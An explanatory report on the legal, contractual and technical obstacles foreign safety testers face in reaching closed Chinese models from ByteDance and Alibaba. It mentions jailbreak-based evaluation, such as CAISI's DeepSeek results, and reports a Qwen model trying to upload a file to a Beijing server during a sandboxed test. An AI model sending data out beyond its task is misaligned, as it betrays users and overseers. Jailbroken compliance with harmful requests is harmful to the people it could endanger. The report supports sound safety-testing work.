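# Barriers to testing closed Chinese AI services from abroad: registration, region locks and law

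## What a tester needs from a closed Chinese model

Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI models in the world, and people outside China have good reason to ask how safe those models are. To find out whether a model will help a stranger design a weapon or break into a company's network, testers send it such requests many times, in many wordings, and grade the responses. Anyone with the hardware can run and test some Chinese models in private. Others run only on their developers' servers, so a tester abroad must first deal with identity checks, country restrictions and possibly the laws of two countries.

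Open-weight and closed models differ in who can obtain their weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on the Chinese industry (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that this frees the user from the developer's app and from its API (application programming interface), the connection through which a program sends questions to a hosted model and receives answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through a service. Meinhardt and colleagues reserve "fully closed" for models that nobody outside the developer can use at all, but the looser sense is the common one. Companies also tend to write "open source" when they mean open-weight, though many people would reserve that phrase for models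 that come with their training data and code, which developers seldom publish.

### Five hundred requests

A researcher outside China might want to test how many of 500 harmful requests a Chinese model will carry out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, ran this kind of test in 2025 on models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. It used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to drop its refusals. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

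If the model is closed, the tester has to send the 500 requests to a hosted service, meaning a model that runs on someone else's servers and that users reach by app, website or API. Pasting 500 questions into a phone app would be tedious, so in practice the tester needs the API. The developer's own API, called first-party access, is preferable. The alternative is a reseller, a company that passes users' requests to a model it did not develop, but the tester then has to trust the reseller about which model answered.

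The programming is the easy part of testing a closed Chinese model. Alibaba Cloud's sample code for one of its Qwen models needs little more than an account key and the model's exact name. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried a new model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI on the day it reached the company's API. He used a single command to ask for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and received the picture and a record of the model's reasoning. A safety tester would send the same kind of command 500 times, with prompts on more troubling subjects.

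A tester needs an account to get an API key, and the account may come with conditions. China requires providers to tie each online account to a verified identity, usually through a mobile number. This real-name registration is the first requirement a foreigner encounters with ByteDance's Doubao models. Some companies run an international edition for users outside mainland China, with its own accounts, servers and terms, but a tester who gets into one still has to check that it offers the model in question.

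The payment card matters more than the price. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word). At 200 tokens per request and 1,000 per answer, the whole set of 500 requests costs about $5.20. Even with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per request, it costs about $50. But a provider may not accept a card from the tester's country, and the card is also evidence of where the tester is. With a region lock, or geofence, a provider refuses service according to the user's country, which it can judge by internet address, phone number, payment card or declared residence. A tester may pass one of these checks and fail another.

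The model also has to stay the same throughout the test. The business journalist 张 reported in June 2026, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, that ByteDance's cloud arm sells a model with a version number, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, and another called Doubao-Seed-Evolving, which the company updates two to four times a month while customers keep the same API connection. This is convenient for businesses but makes test results unreliable. Someone who sends Doubao-Seed-Evolving 250 requests on the third of the month and another 250 on the twentieth has very probably tested two models and will report their average as the result for one. Nobody can repeat the test once the company has replaced the version. A version number helps, though only the provider knows for certain whether the model behind it has changed.

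Speed matters for the same reason. A serious test of 500 requests tries each one in, say, 20 phrasings, which makes 10,000 requests. Sending them takes about 17 hours at ten a minute, or about a week at one a minute. The longer the run, the more likely the provider is to update the model partway through.

A tester also needs permission under the provider's terms, because a provider can't easily tell a researcher's 500 harmful requests from a criminal's. A provider that has not agreed to the test may close the account after the 60th request, leaving the tester no good way to generalize from the answers. Even with the provider's consent, the tester still needs legal authority to send the questions. The tester's own country may ban the software from the tester's computer or prohibit sending some of the data abroad.

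### Which Chinese models are closed

Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly. They include large technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei) and startups (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu). Nearly all the well-known developers publish some weights, but a tester needs to know whether they publish the weights of their best models, which in late 2026 varied by company.

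| Developer | Model | Can outsiders download the weights? | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No | November 2026 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | No; available by API | June 2026 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | No, though ERNIE 4.5 is open-weight | April 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5-Turbo | No, though the older GLM-4.6 is open-weight | April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | November 2026 |
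| Tencent | Hy4 | Yes | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | Yes | Summer 2026 |

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing the weights of its top "Max" models twice within a few months. From January 2025 it withheld them and gave away smaller models. In August 2026 it published weights for Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model that outsiders could download (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). Then on November 16 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, though within the Max line only Qwen3.8-Max had come with downloadable weights. Alibaba promised smaller versions of the new series soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). At the launch, Alibaba also said it had removed training data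 that would improve a model's skill at cyberattacks and had added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An outside tester would want to check these claims, but can do so for this model only through a service.

ByteDance has more consistently kept its main models closed, and its open releases are peripheral to its business. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists a model for understanding screen interfaces, a coding model and a test dataset. The Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and by June 2026 the Doubao models were processing over 180 trillion tokens a day. Doubao is one of the most heavily used model families in China, but foreign testers cannot download it and run it themselves.

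ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued in April 2026 that financial pressure was pushing the Chinese industry towards closed models. Chinese labs cannot lose money on the scale of the American ones (Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, against some $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI), so they need paying customers, and a free download competes with the paid service. The prediction has held up only in part. ChinaTalk's examples of closed flagships included Tencent's, but seven months later Tencent published the weights of Hy4, and Moonshot has also kept publishing. The financial pressure is real, though, and Alibaba's reversal suggests that a company can open one flagship and close the next without much warning.

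### What a download changes

Once the weights are on the tester's own machine, most of the requirements no longer apply. The tester needs no account with the developer and can be in any country the license allows. No provider limits the number of requests per minute. The file does not change during the test, and another laboratory can repeat the test on an identical copy. The test questions also stay on the tester's machine. A license replaces the terms of service, and it may be lenient. The Qwen3.8-Max license sets conditions for companies with very large revenues or more than 100 million monthly users, and no safety tester is that large.

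Hardware is the expensive part. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), so at one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Few teams can run a model that large on their own machines. The rest must rent machines or use an outside host. An outside host has some of the same problems as a hosted service, though the tester can at least choose one that keeps no customer data.

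The downloadable weights may also differ from the hosted product. Alibaba's service for Qwen3.8-Max accepts text, images and video, with inputs of up to a million tokens, while the published weights handle only text and a shorter input. If fifty of the 500 requests contain a photograph, the tester cannot run those fifty on the weights. A provider can also add filters to a hosted model that are not included in the download. A test on downloaded weights is therefore good evidence of what the model can and will do for anyone who runs it, but weaker evidence of what a customer of the official app will see.

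Even developers who release a model's weights usually open the service first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23, 2026 that the model was available by app and API, and promised the weights by November 4; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on November 5. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on November 4 and planned to release the weights "in the coming days", along with system cards, in which developers describe a model and its safety testing. Going by the date in TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), the weights arrived sixteen days after the launch. The wait for the smaller Hy4 flash was two days, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

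Even a two-week gap matters, because the public is already using the model while it is as closed to testers as Qwen4-Max. A government body tested Kimi K3 during such a gap in July 2026. Testers also can't always count on the weights arriving on time. *Qwen3.8-Max*, on the company blog noze, contrasted DeepSeek, which had put the weights of V4 Flash 0731 online under the permissive MIT license, with Alibaba, which at that point had offered only "next week" for Qwen3.8-Max. It advised would-be users to plan around a promise of weights only when it comes with a date, a license and a model card (a technical description of the model), a rule that testers could reasonably apply too.

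### Who tests, and what can stop them

Several kinds of organization test Chinese models, and they work under different rules. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is also a government body. University groups and nonprofits run tests too, as do companies with an interest in what their customers install. According to Stan, the AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, one sealed off from real systems. A rule for federal agencies can stop CAISI from testing without affecting Cohere. A university may be subject to state as well as national rules, and a private company also has to consider its contracts with customers.

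The barriers come from several sources, and a different party has the power to lift each one. The provider sets region locks, rate limits and terms of use, and can waive them for a tester it trusts, perhaps after a single email. The Chinese state imposes real-name registration, which binds the provider, so a sympathetic employee at ByteDance cannot waive it. The tester's own government may have a government-device ban, a rule that keeps named software off equipment or networks owned by a public body. The 2026 order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies is an example, and only the government that made such a rule can write an exception for testing. These barriers can be hard for a tester to tell apart. A sign-up page that rejects a foreign phone number looks the same whether the company is obeying a regulation or has decided not to serve that market, and the tester needs to know which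 it is before asking anyone for an exception.

The remaining barrier is the tester's own security policy. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation partly used private benchmarks, which are unpublished sets of test questions that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Sending such questions to a developer's server gives the developer a copy. If the developer then trains on them, its next model may do well on the test without having become any safer, and the tester has to write new questions. Even when the law allows the test, a laboratory may decide that one set of results does not justify exposing the questions, and leave the model untested.

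## ByteDance's Doubao models: identity checks in China and a region lock abroad

ByteDance sells its Doubao models through separate services in mainland China and abroad. People in mainland China use the Doubao app and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's Chinese cloud. People elsewhere use the Dola app and BytePlus, an international cloud that offers the models through its ModelArk service. Foreign testers face an identity check on the Chinese services and a list of accepted countries on the international ones. The United States appears to be missing from that list, so American testers have the least access, because the international service does not accept them and the Chinese one asks for documents they may not have.

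### The law behind the phone number

The identity check comes from China's Cybersecurity Law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, gives the current text. Under Article 26, companies that provide internet access, phone lines or "services such as information publication or instant messaging" must ask users for their true identity at sign-up and refuse anyone who doesn't give it. Guides written before 2026 call this Article 24, because an amendment has since moved many articles along by two places. The legislature passed it in October 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows the same shift for the article on protecting user information, from 40 to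 42.

Regulators first order a company that skips the identity check to correct the violation. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, Article 64 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000), and the managers responsible can each be fined up to 100,000 yuan more. These fines are small for a company of ByteDance's size, but regulators can also close the app or revoke the company's operating license.

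The duty to check identity depends on where the network is, not on the user's nationality. The law covers networks "within the People's Republic of China", which CSET's translator takes to mean the mainland, excluding Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A researcher in Toronto who opens an account on a mainland cloud therefore faces the same check as a student in Chengdu. If ByteDance serves that researcher from Malaysia, this law does not require the check.

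Article 26 does not mention phone numbers, which appear instead in lower-level rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its 2022 rules on user accounts and on mobile apps let a provider verify someone by mobile number, identity-card number or, for an organization, unified social credit code, the 18-character number that every registered Chinese company has. Its "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, repeat this list for services that generate text, images, audio or video. The deep synthesis rules fit a chatbot better than Article 26 does, since a chatbot neither publishes its users' information nor carries messages between them.

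Providers like to verify users by mobile number because Chinese carriers have had to record the identity of new subscribers since 2013. Texting a code to a Chinese number therefore ties an account to a known person in seconds. With a Canadian number, the code shows only that the user has access to a Canadian phone.

The older rules kept the identity check in force, although the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the regulator and six other agencies issued in July 2023, do not include it. Article 9 of the April 2023 draft required the check, with reference to the Cybersecurity Law, but the final Article 9 requires only a service agreement between the provider and the user.

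Article 2 of the Interim Measures applies them to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a service that ByteDance offers only abroad. They probably cover Volcano Engine, because Article 22 counts a company that supplies a model through an API as a provider. Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. That exemption doesn't help a researcher who wants a Volcano Engine account, because the duty to check identities falls on ByteDance and comes from other rules.

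Article 14 of the measures is more relevant to the 500 harmful requests. A provider that finds that someone is using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the case to the authorities. A safety test that breaks no law could still prompt such a report, and a Volcano Engine account is tied to a verified name. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, whether or not Chinese authorities ask to see them.

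### Registering with Volcano Engine

Developers' guides agree that Volcano Engine checks identity but differ on whether signing up requires a Chinese phone number. Tavo's *Doubao API* describes signing up with a phone number or a corporate email address and then completing personal or enterprise verification in the console. JadeGate, a site that compares models, lists a Chinese phone number and identity verification as requirements and rates direct access from abroad as "No / Limited". If Tavo is right about the email address, a foreign company can open an account without a Chinese phone, but it must still pass verification.

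Other Chinese cloud providers also verify identity. Huawei Cloud requires documents such as a passport or business license before anyone can buy its services in mainland China, and its *Real-Name Authentication Overview* gives compliance with the law as one reason. Tencent Cloud also requires verification for mainland services, and its *Identity Verification Overview* describes separate procedures for individuals and enterprises. Huawei's acceptance of passports is encouraging because Huawei and Volcano Engine are subject to the same Cybersecurity Law, which requires a true identity but not necessarily a Chinese one. If Volcano Engine rejects a foreign passport, the cause is probably its own procedures, which it could change.

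Identity checks may be harder for a foreign organization to pass than for a foreign individual, who at least has a passport. A foreign university has no unified social credit code, and an online form designed for Chinese business licenses may not accept its documents. A Chinese subsidiary or a partner institution in China could register in its own name, but the account would then belong to that partner, which would have to answer for the harmful requests sent during testing. Few partners would agree to that without a contract.

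Verification also affects payment. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts models from several developers, doesn't let unverified customers add money to their accounts, citing the Cybersecurity Law. JadeGate lists Alipay (the Chinese payment app) and bank transfer as the ways to pay for Volcano Engine. It puts the price of Seed 2.0 Pro, ByteDance's leading model in early 2026, at $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens. A tester with an accepted way to pay would spend about $1.23 on all 500 requests, at 200 tokens per request and 1,000 per answer.

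### How a region lock works

A provider can refuse a foreign user at several points between the sign-up page and the model's answer. American companies also use region locks and document them clearly. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires users of the Claude website to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes a refusal that appears when someone in an unsupported country tries to sign up or create an API key. Someone who opened an account at home could still be unable to create a key while working abroad.

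Providers also divide customers by region without refusing any of them. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, registers mainland users of its AI platform by mobile number and overseas users by email, then gives each group different server addresses and keys. BytePlus similarly divides its international edition by region. TanStack, which makes open-source programming tools, warns in its guide *BytePlus* that a key issued for one region does not work in another. A tester who sends an Asian key to the European server could easily mistake the resulting error for a region lock, but using the server address for the key's region fixes it.

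A true region lock means the provider has decided not to serve the country, and a tester should treat the refusal as final unless the provider makes an exception. If a tester disguises their location, the provider may close the account partway through the test, the published results would depend on a breach of the provider's terms, and other laboratories could not properly repeat the test.

### BytePlus and its list of countries

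For testers in accepted countries, BytePlus is a much easier way to reach ByteDance's models. Select Translate's *Dola Seed*, a setup guide for a translation tool, lists the steps as opening a ModelArk account, verifying it, activating a model and creating an API key. Opper, a company that connects customers to many AI providers, says in *BytePlus* that the servers are in Malaysia and that some models are also available from Ireland. According to TanStack, the European service handles chat and images, but ByteDance's Seedance video models run only in Asia. None of the guides lists a Chinese phone number as a requirement.

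The fullest account of which countries BytePlus accepts is second-hand. *Doubao AI*, a blog post by the developer Fujino from around March 2026, reports that BytePlus lists more than 150 countries where customers can use the ModelArk API, and that the United States is not among them. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* similarly reports that BytePlus opened its video model to business customers in over 100 countries, but not in the United States. Neither source establishes what BytePlus's list contained at the end of 2026, so an American tester should check the current list before giving up.

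If ModelArk accepts customers in 150 countries and Seedance 2.0 reached only a little over 100, BytePlus probably sets the countries separately for at least some models. A tester in an accepted country might open and verify an account only to learn that the model they came for is unavailable, so checking that model's availability first is a sensible precaution. Even without a country restriction, BytePlus can keep a model closed to a particular account. TanStack found that requests to Seedance 2.5 failed with an error until the customer activated the model in the console, so such an error doesn't prove there is a region lock.

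### Doubao and Dola

Like the clouds, the consumer apps are split between China and abroad. The Doubao app is for China, and its accounts are subject to the real-name rules. Tavo describes several ways to register, including through an account on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Registering this way avoids a verification code, but Douyin is subject to the same rules, so a foreigner without a Chinese phone number may face the same check there.

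Dola has a different operator, which Fujino identifies as SPRING (SG) PTE. LTD., a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. The app launched as Cici in August 2023 and was renamed Dola in December 2025. According to Fujino, it is available in Mexico, the United Kingdom, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, but not in the United States, Canada, Australia or China.

A tester who gets into Dola may still not be testing Doubao. In January 2024 a ByteDance spokesperson confirmed that Cici ran on OpenAI's GPT technology, which ByteDance reached through Microsoft's cloud. According to Fujino, ByteDance had not said publicly by March 2026 which model powered Dola. ByteDance now has strong models of its own and has probably switched to them, but that assumption is a poor basis for a safety score. If Dola refused 480 of the 500 requests, the tester could report how the app behaved in Britain that week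 but would not know which model produced the refusals.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected the Chinese app, Doubao, from outside the mainland in November 2025. Fujino reports that the bureau found violations of 10 of 15 security indicators, including collecting screenshots, requesting the user's location and sending data to Chinese servers. An inspector can check for such behavior with one copy of the app and a record of its network traffic, without measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests.

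### The same model on two clouds

ByteDance gives its models different names on the two clouds, which makes it harder to check whether a model is available. Volcano Engine has Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and, according to the vendor Atlas Cloud, a video model named doubao-seedance-2.5. On ModelArk, the 2.1 chat model that TanStack lists is dola-seed-2-1-turbo-260628, and the video model is dreamina-seedance-2-5-260628. The last six digits are evidently a date. For example, the reseller APIYI lists the March 28, 2026 update to Seed 2.0 Pro as seed-2-0-pro-260328.

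Seed 2.0 Pro reached ByteDance's international cloud, BytePlus, later than its Chinese one, Volcano Engine. ByteDance released the Seed 2.0 series on February 14, 2026, and its research team, ByteDance Seed, announced in *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* that customers could use the whole series by API on Volcano Engine. Only the smallest model, Mini, was available on BytePlus at first, and APIYI told its customers that Pro and Lite would follow. The only version of Pro on TanStack's list is dated March 28, six weeks after the Chinese release. The actual delay may have been somewhat shorter if BytePlus offered an earlier version and withdrew it, or somewhat longer if it took some days to put this one online.

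| Model | Release in China, 2026 | On BytePlus ModelArk |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Mini | February 14 | Version dated February 15 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | February 14 | Version dated February 28 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | February 14 | Version dated March 28 |
| Seedance 2.0 (video), API | April 14 | April 14 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite, upgraded | End of April | Version dated April 28 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | June | Not on TanStack's list in August |

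The lag varies between releases. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reports that the Seedance 2.0 API opened on both clouds on the same day, although people in China had been able to use the model since February. The April upgrade to Lite also seems to have reached BytePlus promptly. The lag returned with Seedance 2.5, which Atlas Cloud found running on Volcano Engine when BytePlus had published prices for it but not yet opened the service.

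The last gap in the table matters most for testers. By August 2026, ByteDance had been selling Seed 2.1 Pro in China for about two months, while the only 2.1 chat model on TanStack's list for ModelArk was Turbo. TanStack includes only models that answered a live request, so Pro may have been on ModelArk but closed to TanStack's account. If Pro was absent, a tester in Germany with a working BytePlus account could test 2.1 Turbo or the older 2.0 Pro, but not 2.1 Pro. Results for Turbo would be weak evidence about 2.1 Pro, which could well be more capable and could have different safety training.

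The dated names at least let other laboratories request the same version, and ModelArk was still serving a Seed 1.6 version from June 2025 more than a year later. But TanStack also found that BytePlus retires versions aggressively and that its published lists include names that no longer work. A tester who plans to repeat a test in six months should ask BytePlus how long the version will be available.

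TanStack's developers also found that some models lacked features listed for them in BytePlus's published tables, while others had features the tables marked as unsupported. A short trial run is therefore worthwhile. It should record whether reasoning is on, because a model may refuse a request in one mode and carry it out in the other. ByteDance's Seed models reason before answering unless the user turns this off.

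Even when the versions match, the two services may treat a request differently. Providers covered by the Interim Measures must follow Chinese rules on political content, and JadeGate lists censorship among the drawbacks of Seed 2.0 Pro. Abroad, BytePlus blocks realistic human faces as source material for Seedance 2.0 and filters out copyrighted content to avoid legal trouble, according to The Decoder. If ByteDance adjusts its chat models similarly, results from ModelArk may not carry over to the Doubao app.

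### Why the United States is missing

ByteDance could make an exception for an American laboratory if the company itself chose to keep its models out of the United States, but perhaps not if a law requires it to.

Fujino concludes that the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, signed in April 2024, leaves Americans "legally locked out" of Doubao and Dola. The act is best known for its effect on TikTok, but it covers every application that ByteDance or its subsidiaries operate. When TikTok became unavailable to American users on January 19, 2025, so did ByteDance's CapCut and Lemon8. Fujino's conclusion overstates the law, which forbids app stores and hosting companies to carry these applications but sets no penalty for people who use them. The act applies to websites and to desktop, mobile and immersive apps. It is far from clear whether an API for developers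 counts as any of these, so the act explains the absence of Dola better than the absence of ModelArk.

The act may well be keeping Dola out of the United States today, but it can't have been the original reason either. By Fujino's own account, Cici was never available in the United States, and it launched eight months before the act became law. An American statute also wouldn't lead ByteDance to keep Dola out of Canada and Australia.

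Political exposure fits the dates better. By 2023 American politicians were already trying to ban TikTok, and a ByteDance chatbot that recorded people's private conversations would have made an easy target. ByteDance showed similar caution in March 2026, when CapCut began offering Seedance 2.0 but left out the United States and India, which The Next Web (2026) called the company's two most complex regulatory markets. India had banned TikTok in 2020.

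ByteDance also has a better-documented commercial reason to keep Seedance out of the United States. Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros and Netflix threatened legal action over copyright after users made videos with Hollywood stars and characters, and The Decoder reports that ByteDance delayed the worldwide release as a result. Selling the model in the studios' home market would make lawsuits more likely. A chat model carries less of this risk, so the dispute doesn't explain why Americans can't buy Seed 2.0 Pro from BytePlus.

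ByteDance's public statements do little to explain the region lock. In The Standard's *ByteDance quietly rolls out SeeDance 2.0 globally*, CapCut promises more regions soon and describes its safeguards, but gives no reason for any country's absence. Neither Fujino nor The Decoder quotes ByteDance on why the United States is missing. The legal, political and commercial explanations all come from outsiders, and the evidence does not show which is right for the chat models.

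An American laboratory can still ask BytePlus for research access, and the reply might at least show which explanation is correct. The laboratory could also have a partner in an accepted country run the test, if BytePlus's terms allow that, or go through a reseller. Alibaba is more willing to take foreign customers.

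## Alibaba's closed Qwen models: foreign accounts accepted, on conditions

The United States is an ordinary market for Alibaba, though it is apparently missing from BytePlus's list of countries. Qwen Cloud, Alibaba's international AI model service, contracts with American customers through a US subsidiary, British customers through a London company and EU customers through a Dutch one. Alibaba's place on a Pentagon list of Chinese companies is a separate problem for some American testers. Some customers could use Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, from November 11, 2026, five days before its general launch there, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). At the prices Stan gives ($1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens), the 500 harmful requests would cost about $2.40.

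Outside tests of this model would be useful because nearly everything known about its safety comes from Alibaba. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reports that Alibaba told Reuters its own evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly expand users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. The score on a test of writing secure code rose from 8% for the previous model to 14.7%, which is still low. Radar Digital also describes a survey by the consultancy SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. The survey found published safety results for only 31 releases, and for only nine by release day. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

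### Opening an account

Alibaba Cloud has a Chinese website and an international one, and a foreigner needs the international one. The Chinese site requires a mobile number from mainland China and real-name verification before a customer can buy or use anything. The international site requires an email address and a mobile number from outside the mainland, and customers need to verify their identity only for a credit line or resources located in mainland China. They can pay by Visa, MasterCard or PayPal, depending on the country, whereas the Chinese site takes Alipay, WeChat Pay, UnionPay and corporate bank transfers. Customers cannot convert an account from one site to the other.

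The phone number requirement may cause trouble for people who have recently moved. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Why do I have to select country/region when I sign up*, a help page from 2024 or earlier, the number must belong to the country where the customer currently lives. A visiting researcher in Berlin with a Brazilian number could fail this check without encountering a region lock. Alibaba doesn't require a payment method at sign-up, but it does before the first purchase.

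An account on the international site gives access to Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for calling AI models. Sign-up is simpler on Qwen Cloud, which sells the same family of models. Qwen Cloud's *Account & access* lists two ways to sign up, with a GitHub account or a code sent by email, and neither involves a phone number. A laboratory that already uses Alibaba Cloud may still have trouble signing up, because Qwen Cloud accepts only main accounts, not the sub-accounts that organizations give their staff. It also rejects email addresses already registered on the Chinese site.

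Registration is easy, but Qwen Cloud's customer agreement lets it demand more information later for "risk control, fraud prevention and compliance procedures", and a few thousand requests about explosives would probably prompt such a demand. Customers in Britain, Switzerland and other European countries outside the European Economic Area must use the service in the course of their trade or profession. A university researcher presumably qualifies, but an amateur testing models may not.

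### Where the questions go

Model Studio has six regions: Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* explains that the region determines where Alibaba stores requests and answers, while a separate setting, the service deployment scope, determines where the model runs. Each request goes first to the chosen region, which forwards it in encrypted form to a computer within the scope and receives the answer back. A customer using the Frankfurt region can limit the scope to the EU or choose "Global", and Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong also offer a local or global scope.

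Alibaba Cloud's "Global" setting gives access to more computing power, but the company's March 2026 description of it did not exclude computers in mainland China. In the same documentation, Alibaba Cloud described the "International" setting as using computers outside the mainland. The local scopes are safer than Global for a laboratory that wants to keep its questions out of mainland China.

The contract guarantees less than the documentation describes. Under the terms for models, Qwen Cloud may store and process a customer's content in any country where it, its affiliates or its subcontractors have facilities for the service. It agrees to use that content only as needed to run the service or obey the law. Because the documentation only describes how Alibaba has set up the system, a laboratory that must keep its questions in Frankfurt would want that in a signed agreement.

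Under the same terms, Alibaba will not use a customer's prompts or the answers to improve its models unless the customer separately agrees, which gives private test questions some protection. This protection does not cover Try AI, a feature with its own terms, under which Qwen Cloud treats everything users enter as "non-confidential and non-proprietary" and may use it to develop the product. A tester who enters even a few private benchmark questions into Try AI may make those questions permanently unreliable for testing.

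### What only Beijing offers

Qwen4-Max is available in several Model Studio regions, according to Radar Digital, but Alibaba may offer other closed models only in Beijing. Each region has its own model list, which can change at any time. Testers should check the list for the region they plan to use, because an API key for one region doesn't work in another.

In late November 2026, Alibaba Cloud offered fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples) only in Beijing. A little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and safety testers using the Singapore region cannot measure this effect. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation index, Qwen3.8-Max can read PDF files directly only through the Beijing service, so a test that hides harmful instructions in a PDF has to run there too.

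The Beijing region also offers the most consistent setup for testing. Alibaba Cloud's *Deployment overview*, from March 2026, applies only to that region and describes how customers can rent computing power reserved for one model. The available models included Qwen3-Max-2025-09-23, a version with its date in the name. A customer who calls "qwen4-max", the undated name in Alibaba's sample code, has less assurance that the model will stay the same from one week to the next. The contract lets Alibaba change or remove an API and decide whether older versions stay available.

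Foreign testers may be able to use Alibaba Cloud's Beijing region, because the company lets international customers buy resources in mainland China if they complete real-name verification. Chinese law then applies to those resources. These conditions are a much smaller obstacle than the one at Volcano Engine, where a foreigner may need a Chinese phone to register. But the tester then has to send 500 harmful requests to a mainland service under a verified name, and some laboratories will not want to do that.

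### The contract, read by a safety tester

The Qwen Cloud customer agreement, last updated on August 27, 2026, has no clause on benchmarking, whereas some software companies forbid customers to publish performance tests. But the agreement also binds customers to the website's terms of use and to every service policy Alibaba publishes there, and those could restrict benchmarking.

The clause on security testing is more worrying. Customers may not "probe, test, or scan the vulnerability of any System", and the definition of a system includes software applications related to the service. This looks like an ordinary ban on hacking Alibaba's servers, and asking Qwen4-Max for a phishing email is not hacking. Jailbreaking is harder to classify because it involves looking for a weakness in the model, which Alibaba could plausibly argue is a software application.

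The additional terms for models make jailbreaks riskier still. Customers may not interfere with any "protection or access control measure incorporated into Models", and a trained refusal could count as one. Qwen Cloud can also suspend a customer for anything it regards as "circumventing controls". The Try AI terms are the most explicit. They forbid prompt injections (inputs that smuggle in instructions) and anything else likely to get around the feature's restrictions. A tester who sends 500 plain harmful requests therefore takes less risk under these terms than one who tries each request with 20 jailbreaks, though the second test reveals more about the model.

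Even plain requests may break the content rules, which bar customers from submitting material that involves computer viruses or is objectionable on grounds of "public order, public security, national harmony". A question about making a nerve agent could easily fall under public security. A question about Tibetan independence, which a tester might include to measure censorship, could fall under national harmony. Applying these terms to a researcher's question would be a stretch, but they are vague enough that Alibaba could do it.

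Alibaba's terms seem to allow automated testing, although one clause forbids customers to "systematically retrieve Materials" to compile a database, whether by robot or by hand. A file of 10,000 model answers is certainly a database, but the terms for models class the answers as the customer's own content and let the customer use them, and these terms override the general agreement where the two conflict. Alibaba Cloud's documentation for the Chinese site also recommends its batch service for "model evaluation". The service processes up to 50,000 requests from a single file at half price, so the whole set of 500 requests in 20 phrasings would fit in one file. The tester would have to use Beijing or Singapore, the only regions with batch processing, and the service would have to cover the model in question. The tester would also need to pay by the token, because Alibaba's cheaper Coding Plan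 subscription prohibits calls from scripts.

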